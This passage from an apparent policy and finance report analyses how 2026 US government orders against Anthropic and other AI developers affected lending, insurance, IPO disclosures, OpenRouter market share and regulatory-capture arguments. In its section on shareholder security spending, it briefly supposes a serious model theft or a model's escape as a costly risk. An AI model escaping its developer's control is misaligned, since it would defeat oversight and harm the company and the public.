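Broadcom's promise protects the senior lenders if a restriction ruins Anthropic. In the October deal, Broadcom agreed to make up the difference if the chips sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $60 billion was outstanding and the chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. The senior lenders would get most or all of their money back, and the junior lenders would get little or nothing. The chips would probably hold their value better if the government restricted only Anthropic, because other developers could use them. A ban on all frontier models would hurt both Anthropic and the chips' resale price.

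### Insurance against a government order

There is little public evidence that developers can insure themselves against an order like the one in June. Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, such as a fire, and the order did not damage Anthropic's data centres. Political-risk insurance mostly covers investments abroad against the actions of foreign governments, so it is a poor fit for an American company whose own government shuts down its product.

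A specialised insurance policy would be hard to price. Insurers set premiums by looking at many similar past losses, and the June shutdown was the first of its kind. A developer can also influence the outcome through the safeguards it builds and how it negotiates, so an insurer would worry that a well-insured company might concede less to officials. For now, developers have to cover this risk themselves by holding cash, which leaves them less to spend on computing.

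### The case that government attention raises value

Some investors might take a restriction as a sign that a product is powerful, but that sign is of limited use if the company can't sell the product. Linthicum argued that anyone who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. On this view, the June order confirmed that Fable 5 was unusually capable, though investors could already learn that from Anthropic's sales. Semafor reported that most of the company's fights with Washington had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire but had also complicated its plans to go public.

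Regulation could also protect established developers by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. In the first example, if weaker competition raised growth from 8% to 9%, that would fully offset a rise in the required return from 12% to 13%. Rules that apply to every developer, such as security standards with high fixed costs, could plausibly have this effect. An order against a single company would not, because its rivals can go on selling. The two most severe restrictions of 2026, the June order and the supply-chain-risk designations, each targeted a single company.

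A government that considers a technology vital may also spend public money on it. Such spending could become important if Washington ever pays for the stronger security it wants, but government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In October Anthropic itself committed $150 million to the Genesis Mission, a federal research programme, to support the use of Claude at more than 15 science agencies.

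## How government restrictions affect public listings

A developer that lists on a stock exchange can raise more money than most private investors could supply, but it has to publish accounts and warnings that a private company can withhold. Anthropic listed in November 2026, five months after the June order, and sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. Government restrictions clearly had not stopped investors from buying. They may have lowered the price, but nobody can tell by how much, because AI shares were falling and Anthropic's growth was slowing. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Sam Altman gave safety as the reason.

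### What a listed company has to disclose

A company can't sell shares to the public until its S-1 takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. The filing includes a prospectus and audited annual accounts. A company can first send a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and respond to its questions before competitors see the figures. It must then publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

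Buyers can sue if the S-1 misstated something important or left out something important that the law required. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, though its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the sale price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they fell as low as $73.85 in their first week, a paper loss of about $10.3 billion across the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's S-1 was misleading. Even if someone did, the company could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the loss, such as a general fall in AI shares.

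The SEC requires a listed company to report its results every quarter and to announce certain events within four business days. These include the end of a major contract and a cyberattack that the company judges to be material. Information is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. A government order to stop selling a model isn't on the SEC's list, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic chose to list, separately requires companies to publish material news promptly except in unusual circumstances. If an event may never happen, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. A 5% chance of losing half the company's sales would probably be material, while a two-day delay might not be, even if it were certain to happen.

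Anthropic announced the June order on the evening it arrived, although the company was still private. Anthropic wrote that Commerce's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". A listed company in that position could tell shareholders that it had withdrawn a product, but not what would allow it to offer the product again.

### When the test result is classified

The government's pre-release review could create a harder problem. Suppose a listed developer expects a new model to bring in $20 billion next year. The week before the developer is due to publish its quarterly results, the NSA finds that the model crosses the classified threshold, and officials say privately that they want its release delayed for months.

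SEC rules forbid companies to put classified information in their filings. Instead, the company files a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified, and may rely on that statement. So a developer would not break the law by leaving out a model's score if the score were classified.

Even if the score is classified, the delay might not be. Defence contractors already make this kind of distinction. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost $950 million on a classified aeronautics programme, without saying what the programme was. A developer could likewise announce a delayed launch without giving a reason. But the review is known to test hacking ability, so foreign governments could guess roughly what the NSA had found from an unexplained delay. The agency might therefore want the delay kept secret too.

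Saying nothing is often safer than giving a partial account. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a company may not leave out facts that make its other statements misleading. A developer that had promised a launch "in the coming weeks" would have to correct the promise or risk a lawsuit. An S-1 filing carries more legal risk because it must describe known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue. If the NSA's finding arrived just before a share sale, postponing the sale might be safest.

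No court appears to have decided whether a launch delay counts as classified information when its cause is classified. It is also unclear how a shareholder lawsuit would proceed, because the government can keep state secrets out of court, which could leave shareholders unable to prove their case or the company unable to defend itself. The SEC has an explicit exception for cyberattacks that lets the attorney general postpone a company's announcement for up to 120 days in extraordinary circumstances if disclosure would endanger national security. It has no matching exception for a launch delayed because a model performed too well on a test.

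The rule on classified information would not have covered everything the government kept secret in 2026. Commerce doesn't publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic, but they aren't necessarily classified. The secrecy also makes insider trading harder to police. Anyone who knows a test result is barred from trading on it, but the review involves many people outside the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

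Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. Risk factors, where a company tells investors what could harm it, take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, noted that such long lists are common. Companies have a legal reason to write them, since having warned investors is a defence if things go wrong. But companies have to be honest in these warnings about what has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over allegations that it had described a security problem as a mere possibility after discovering one. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how likely each danger is, but the events it describes as having already happened deserve attention.

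Those events include the June export order, Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude, and the defence designation. Reuters reported that Anthropic told investors it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the last two. This warning is milder than the loss of billions Anthropic had predicted in court, perhaps because a judge had since blocked the broadest measures and because a company selling shares has no reason to make its losses look large.

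Anthropic also sees a danger of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company could face investigations, enforcement that similar rivals escape, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The IPO filing doesn't name Trump. In it, Anthropic also tells prospective investors that it has backed political groups and expects to keep doing so.

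Other warnings concern possible future restrictions. New rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China and force it to add technical access controls, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*. Anthropic also warns that tighter rules in Western countries would let competitors elsewhere develop and grow faster. Compliance could be difficult because the company's customer checks vary by sales channel, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. A second order based on nationality might therefore cause similar problems to the first.

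Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so shareholders would get something, though perhaps much less than they had hoped the company would be worth. The government usually pays nothing when a regulation only reduces a business's value, so a long ban on the company's best models could be worse for shareholders than a takeover.

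Anthropic says less about whether it would delay a model voluntarily. It tells investors that it might misjudge whether a model is safe enough to release. TheZvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. However, Anthropic's earlier delay to guard a new model against theft suggests that it will accept a short delay with a clear purpose. TheZvi may also be reading too much into cautious drafting, because shareholders would have grounds to sue if Anthropic made a firm promise to hold back models and broke it.

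SpaceX, which listed in June, stresses in its prospectus how much it depends on good relations with the US government, which buys and licenses its launches and controls the radio frequencies its satellites use. Anthropic, by contrast, had to tell investors that it was already in a dispute with the government. SpaceX also owns the frontier developer xAI, so controls on frontier models could affect it too, although its rockets and satellites would still earn money.

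### From the draft to the first trades

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement, which gave it the option to list. The export order came eleven days later. Semafor pointed out that a company would struggle to list at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products was off the market. Fable 5 returned to the market within three weeks, well before the shares were expected to trade.

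Investors at one point expected a listing in October at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Both the date and the valuation slipped.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Price or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft | $965 billion in the May private round |
| Late September | Draft prospectus leaks | Talk of up to $2 trillion |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes the S-1 | Expectations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion |
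| Early November | Investors ask for a lower price | Some see $1.5 trillion as the high end |
| Week of November 9 | Anthropic sets a price range | $70 to $78 a share, or $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion |
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the final price | $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 | Trading begins | Opens at $111.50, closes at $97.17 |
| November 25 | Lowest price so far | $73.85 |
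| December 3 | Record close | $121.04 |

The valuations depend on which shares are counted. The table's figures from November 9 on are based on all of the roughly 18 billion shares. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a market value of $1.63 trillion on December 3, which implies a count of only about 13.3 billion shares. With all shares counted, Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion that day, so comparing CNA's figure with the $1.5 trillion valuation at the sale would badly understate the rise.

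The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported that seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares on the same terms in a private placement. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, enough to cover roughly 20 months of compute commitments at the rate due over the next year.

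The private placement is weak evidence that investors had stopped worrying about the government. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them make chips or provide computing, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on computing, a reason to buy that ordinary shareholders don't have. The public sale, which raised $93.5 billion, is better evidence because its buyers could read 93 pages of warnings and still paid $5 more per share than the top of the original range.

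### Other reasons for a lower price

Government action probably doesn't explain the fall in expectations from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, because the government hadn't imposed any comparable new restriction on Anthropic that autumn. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September left an existing designation in place, and the FTC's subpoenas in October didn't stop any sales.

Companies with no such disputes had trouble listing too. The data-centre operator Switch and the AI infrastructure provider Nscale put off their share sales, and the developer Firmus paused or withdrew its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Reuters mostly blames rising interest rates and volatile markets, though Nscale also had to answer comments from the SEC. Reena Aggarwal, a finance scholar at Georgetown University, gave Taube a similar explanation in *Why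 OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*. Higher rates particularly hurt companies like Anthropic whose profits are far in the future, because investors could earn more interest while they wait.

Anthropic's quarterly growth was also slowing, from about 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. The company left its October revenue blank in an updated filing, and investors were waiting for the figure to see whether growth had recovered. TheZvi reports that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after the third-quarter news. The Hyperliquid contract fell by a similar amount the day after the June order. Neither market is reliable, but the similar falls give no reason to think the order worried traders much more than one disappointing quarter did.

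A financial economist would normally look for the effect of a government order with an event study. This compares the change in a company's share price with the change one would expect from the market that day:

$$A = R - (a + bR_m)$$

*R* is the return on the company's shares, *R<sub>m</sub>* is the return on the market, and *a* and *b* describe how the shares usually move with the market. *A* is the rest of the company's return. If *a* is zero and Anthropic's shares usually move one and a half times as much as AI shares overall, a 4% fall in AI shares would normally come with a 6% fall in Anthropic's. If Anthropic's fell 9%, the extra 3 percentage points might be due to the order.

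This method can't recover the effect of the 2026 restrictions, because Anthropic had no stock-market price when the government imposed them. Any discount was already part of the $83. The method would also work poorly for a new order, because Anthropic's shares swing so much. If their unexplained daily movement is typically 6%, distinguishing a true effect of 3% from chance with the usual degree of confidence would take about 16 similar orders, far more than a single order affecting a single listing.

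Comparing Anthropic with other developers doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI has no listed shares, Google gets most of its income from advertising, and SpaceX also launches rockets. New shares can also move a lot for other reasons. SpaceX's share price went from $135 at the sale to more than $225 in the third trading session and back to about $138 by the end of November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

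Subtracting the market's fall creates a further difficulty, because government risk helped cause that fall. AI shares dropped sharply after the November midterm elections, partly because investors feared new limits on data centres. The subtraction therefore also removes the effect of any political risk common to Anthropic and its rivals. Anthropic's shares may also have influenced the market, since Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes the listing as widely seen as a proxy for the AI trade.

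Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would pay less for the shares because of this, particularly if disputes like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. These investors would be worried about both the government and how the company responds to it, and probably couldn't say how much of the discount came from each.

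After the listing, Anthropic's shares rose 64% between the low of November 25 and the close on December 3, without a comparable change in the restrictions on the company. Part of the rise may have come from index funds. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, and JPMorgan estimates that funds that track the index will have to buy more than $12 billion of its shares, regardless of their managers' views on export controls (*Anthropic Aktie* (2026)).

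### Why OpenAI waited

In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of OpenAI's safety and alignment work, saying it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases the same month. The company has already filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027.

Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı* reports that Altman, speaking after OpenAI's developer event at the end of September, feared that investors' short-term expectations could clash with slowdowns made for safety. He wanted safety to advance faster than the models' capabilities, but he also thought that delaying a listing too long could do harm.

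Some evidence suggests that he meant it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. A company that had just sold shares on the promise of fast growth would have found both decisions harder to explain.

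OpenAI had financial reasons to wait too. The market for new shares was poor, and the company's losses had deepened in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. An S-1 would also have had to describe the attack on Hugging Face and the investigations that followed. In late November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter. That slowdown came after Altman's announcement, so it can't explain the decision, but it does show what OpenAI avoided by staying private. The public learned of the missed target from a newspaper, and the company had no public share price to protect.

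The government restrictions probably affected the decision to wait only indirectly. Altman didn't cite the limits on GPT-5.6 or the review framework as reasons. But a private company can accept a request to hold back a model without explaining itself to thousands of shareholders, and that freedom matters more when nobody knows how long a review will last.

### Whether shareholders will pay for security

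Altman's worry is based on the assumption that public shareholders would weaken security. The argument is that security costs money and delays products every quarter, while its benefit is that security failures don't happen. An executive under pressure to meet a sales target can therefore postpone the spending, usually without consequences.

However, Rolfes, an investor interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats failures by AI agents as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and a loss of business customers' trust. Shareholders bear the financial cost of all of these, so on this view they should want more security, at least until additional security costs more than it saves.

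Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, extra security costs $2 billion a year, and a serious theft or a model's escape would destroy 20% of the company's value, or $300 billion. The spending is worthwhile for shareholders if it reduces the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than two-thirds of a percentage point. That seems a modest requirement, but shareholders can see the $2 billion in the accounts and cannot observe the probability. They may therefore cut spending they would have supported if they could measure its effect. Credible outside audits would help by giving them evidence about the risk.

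Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares. If a model caused $5 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to Nolan. Even well-informed shareholders would thus choose less security than the public might want. Index funds are a partial exception because they also own shares in most other large companies and would lose money if those companies were harmed.

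At Anthropic, shareholders have little formal power to press either view. TheZvi explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A shareholder campaign against security spending would fail unless the founders joined it. The same arrangement also protects founders who neglect security, so its value depends on their judgement.

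The share price may influence Anthropic's decisions more than shareholder votes do. The company will need to raise more capital, and a low share price would make that expensive. Many employees own shares and may leave if the shares lose much of their value. If investors sold heavily every time the company delayed a model, the founders would feel pressure to avoid delays, even with a majority of the votes.

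Lawsuits could push in the other direction. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee a danger central to the business, and in 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of such a case over the safety of the 737 Max. However, the settlement came after two crashes and compensated for poor oversight that the threat of a suit had not prevented. Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Such suits are rare, and the law strongly protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

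Two weeks of trading is too short a period to show whether the pressure to cut security will be stronger. It would be a better test if Anthropic held back a finished model for several months while OpenAI sold a comparable one. Investors would have to decide whether the delay had protected the company or only cost it sales, probably without seeing the test results that led to it.

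## Who gains and loses in the market

Fixed security costs burden small developers most, though the main state laws exempt the smallest. Customers who get a model early gain a head start on those who have to wait. Chinese and open-weight developers may gain users whom American companies turn away, but Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on a popular platform almost three months before the June order, partly because of their low prices. The largest American developers have asked for stricter rules and for permission to coordinate on safety. Critics suspect them of trying to shut out rivals, although government restrictions have hurt these large developers too.

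### Compliance costs and company size

Some security costs grow with the amount of computing a developer uses. OpenAI's monitors add roughly 20% to the computing used by the models they check, so a company using a tenth as much computing would pay about a tenth as much for monitoring. Other costs hardly depend on size, because spy agencies don't send weaker teams against smaller developers, and auditors have to ask small developers many of the same questions as large ones.

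Suppose these fixed compliance costs come to $20 million a year. Anthropic, which would take in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, would spend 0.03% of its revenue on them. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4%. If that developer's profit margin were 10% before these costs, they would take 40% of its profit.

The laws in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they exempt most start-ups. But a developer whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend all of the added $20 million on compliance. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would cross the threshold too quickly for this to matter, while a slower-growing one might try to stay below it.

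In June, Anthropic proposed federal rules that also use a computing threshold. They would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules could therefore cover a start-up with rich backers and no sales. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the computing test with one based on models' abilities, because dangerous abilities will probably become cheaper to train. This change is sensible for safety, but it could extend the rules to smaller companies if the financial tests were also dropped.

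Evaluators can be expensive. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace. The same fee would take 40% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million a year. A smaller developer would presumably hire a cheaper evaluator, but it might then have trouble convincing a bank that its evaluations were as good.

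Mandatory waits can hurt the leading developer more than its competitors. On November 30, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the leader's wait, a company a few months behind could close some of the gap, unless one of its own models triggered the same rule.

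### Early access as a commercial advantage

A security firm that gets a powerful model first can find flaws in its clients' software before competing firms can, and use those discoveries to win more clients. A cloud platform can benefit similarly if its approved customers can use a model that other platforms lack. Project Glasswing's early members included security vendors and large technology companies such as Google, which sells cloud services and develops its own frontier models.

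aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, cites an argument that Glasswing may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Glasswing's members share technical information with each other and got exclusive access to Mythos Preview. The argument is plausible where members compete directly with firms left outside. However, when a member repairs a flaw in a browser, everyone who uses the browser benefits, including the member's competitors.

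The government's part in choosing customers is a separate problem. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) quotes Altman objecting to "the government picking winners and losers for access to AI". About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 roughly 13 days before everyone else. That lead was short, and no public figures show how much business those companies gained from it. Glasswing members had a much longer lead, because Anthropic did not add Mythos models to its ordinary verification programme until October.

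Foreign companies had the most reason to complain. On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while their foreign competitors still had to wait.

Developers may also gain from giving the government early access to their models. RUSI argues that this can become "a moat and a procurement advantage", where a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a company's customers. A developer that helps officials test its model gets to know the people who influence federal purchases. But cooperation doesn't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and still received the June order.

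### The move to open-weight and Chinese models

The best public evidence on switching between models comes from OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of them through one connection. Its customers can change models easily, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes.

Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter long before June. They averaged 11% of traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* shows that they have stayed ahead of American models since around March 19. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models in the week before the order's first weekend all came from Chinese companies.

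*Quantitative Analysis* collected OpenRouter's figures for the weeks around the order, which arrived on the evening of June 12. The table groups the figures for four Chinese developers.

| Share of tokens (%) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Z.ai, which makes the GLM models | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
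| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |

Z.ai seems to have taken share mainly from other Chinese companies. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak, but the table gives little support for this. Anthropic's peak week included the launch of Fable 5, so the week before is a fairer starting point. From that week to the end of June, Anthropic lost 1.5 points, and Google lost 3.2 even though it faced no order. The five Chinese developers' combined share slipped from 66.8% to 65.8% while Z.ai grew.

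Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter grew over the month, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last, because total traffic rose by a third. The order may still have prevented further growth from Fable 5.

Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Daily traffic figures help to separate the effect of this release from that of the order. If the order had sent users to Z.ai, its older model should have gained traffic on the weekend after June 12. Instead, that model's traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday. It was still only 50 billion on Monday, when companies that had waited for the working week could have switched. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

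These numbers are rough. The table shows no share for Z.ai in early June, although the daily figures imply nearly 2%. A separate CNBC count put Chinese models at 48% of traffic and American ones at 32% in the last week of June. 一色's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* cites that count and reports that American companies sent a record 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July.

In the week of September 7–13, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion of OpenRouter's 127 trillion tokens and American models handled 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The Chinese share was again 48%, so it doesn't appear to have kept rising after the summer's restrictions. The American share was 17%, but its apparent fall since June is hard to interpret because the published totals don't assign about a third of the tokens to either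 country.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, because many companies buy directly from developers or through large cloud platforms. Token counts are a poor measure of revenue. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the spread of cheap Chinese models reduced revenue per token by about 60%. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, even as American models were losing share on OpenRouter.

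Price is the most obvious reason for the shift. 一色 calculates that in August, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $60 with Fable 5, $35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $18 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $5.80 with GLM-5.2. The savings per task can be smaller, since GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. Even so, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and said the switch saved millions. Anthropic has since lowered its prices, but its Mythos 5.2 costs at least $48 on the same measure, still well above the Chinese models' August prices.

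Open-weight models have also improved. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, led open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

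A customer can use more than one model. Suppose 100 coding tasks cost $10 each with Opus 5.5 and $1 each with Ergo, and Ergo fails at 35 of them. The customer could try Ergo on everything for $100, then send the failures to Opus for $350. It would spend $450 instead of the $1,000 that Opus alone would cost, and Anthropic would lose 65% of its sales to that customer without any government order. This assumes the customer can spot the failures at little cost, which is easier with code than with legal advice.

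Restrictions can strengthen this pull towards open-weight models. Nobody can switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded, and the government's review framework excludes open-weight models. A company worried about sending data to China can run a Chinese model on American servers, or use Ergo. But these advantages and the price gap existed before June, so OpenRouter's figures can't show how much the order added.

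### Moonshot's way of limiting misuse

An open-weight developer can't check who runs its model, but it can limit what the model learns in training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the gain it would have made without the removal. Much of its remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill.

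This method requires no identity checks and works even when the user is lying. But it also weakens the model for defenders, who can't apply for an unrestricted version as they can with Claude. Anyone can keep the public weights forever, and an attacker with enough money could train them on the missing material. Moonshot's precaution therefore makes misuse somewhat harder, but the reduction in capability is modest, at nine and a half points on a test.

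### What foreign buyers and governments have done

Foreign customers have good reason to keep a second supplier ready. Suppose a company in Munich would lose $1 million a day without its model and sees a 5% yearly chance of another 18-day shutdown. Its expected loss is $900,000 a year, so a backup is worth buying if it costs less than that. A second American model would be enough if the next order covered only one developer, as in June. If the order covered every American developer, the company would need a foreign model or weights it had already downloaded.

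The risk to foreigners may have grown since June. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect customers' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic could then obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers, who also lost Fable 5 the first time, would have much less reason to object.

Governments and companies abroad have announced several projects, but few of them are clearly responses to the order.

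| Place | What happened | Link to the June order |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission proposed measures to expand computing capacity and develop European AI tools | Probably slight, since such proposals take months to prepare |
| United Kingdom | BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others announced plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" | Possible, but the plan had no finished model behind it |
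| Singapore | The national AI programme was already building on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in June | None apparent |
| Japan | Sakana AI launched Fugu, a small model that coordinates other models | Useful for spreading work among suppliers, but Sakana had presumably begun it earlier |
| China | The security company 360 launched Tulongfeng, which its founder called China's version of Mythos | More a response to Mythos than to the order |

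The European and British items are statements of intent. Singapore's programme and the two launches are decisions, but they would probably have happened anyway. Public cases of a European or Asian government or large company dropping Anthropic because of the order are hard to find. Customers who wanted a European supplier also had few proven choices. The French developer Mistral handled only 0.6% of OpenRouter's tokens over the year to August, according to JDN.

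RUSI expects the restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models and AI of their own. A shift over several years is a reasonable expectation, because public purchasing is slow and a frontier model takes enormous computing power. In the meantime, American companies can try to reassure foreign buyers. Microsoft, for instance, has promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there, whereas Anthropic complied with the June order within hours and never sued.

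### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up protecting established companies instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugmakers can't enter the market, and suggests that Anthropic may be doing something similar.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how mandatory outside evaluation could benefit Anthropic. The company accepts outside evaluators voluntarily and asks governments to require them at every competitor. The cost is a handicap while Anthropic alone bears it, but a rule that imposes it on every developer can favor the company best able to afford it. Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still profit from such a rule.

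The suspicion is strongest for open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei argues that they are harder to keep safe because a developer can't withdraw access or update safeguards after releasing the weights. He is right, but a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out open-weight frontier models, and Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors.

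David Sacks also makes the capture argument, but he warns that a testing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune (2026)). Both could happen at once, because American rules could hold back an American start-up while Moonshot went on publishing weights in Beijing. The largest American developers would then be protected from small domestic rivals but not from the Chinese models already taking tokens from them, unless Washington restricted those models as well.

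Defenders of the large developers can point to how much government action has hurt them. On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. Two days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI then had to delay GPT-5.6, and the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from defence work.

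This is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because none of those measures was the law the companies were asking for. A company might well want a predictable statute because unpredictable orders have hurt it. The limits Anthropic has placed on its own work are better evidence. Mynavi News reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. A company interested only in burdening its rivals would have little reason to hold back its own model first.

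The text of the rules matters more than anyone's motives. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt most small companies, which weakens the regulatory capture argument. The argument would be stronger if the rules imposed a general licence requirement on open-weight models, or required developers to hire evaluators on the scale of the reported Accenture contract.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

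On September 12, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

The companies want legal protection because competitors who agree to slow down are also agreeing to offer customers less. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court applying the Sherman Act could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

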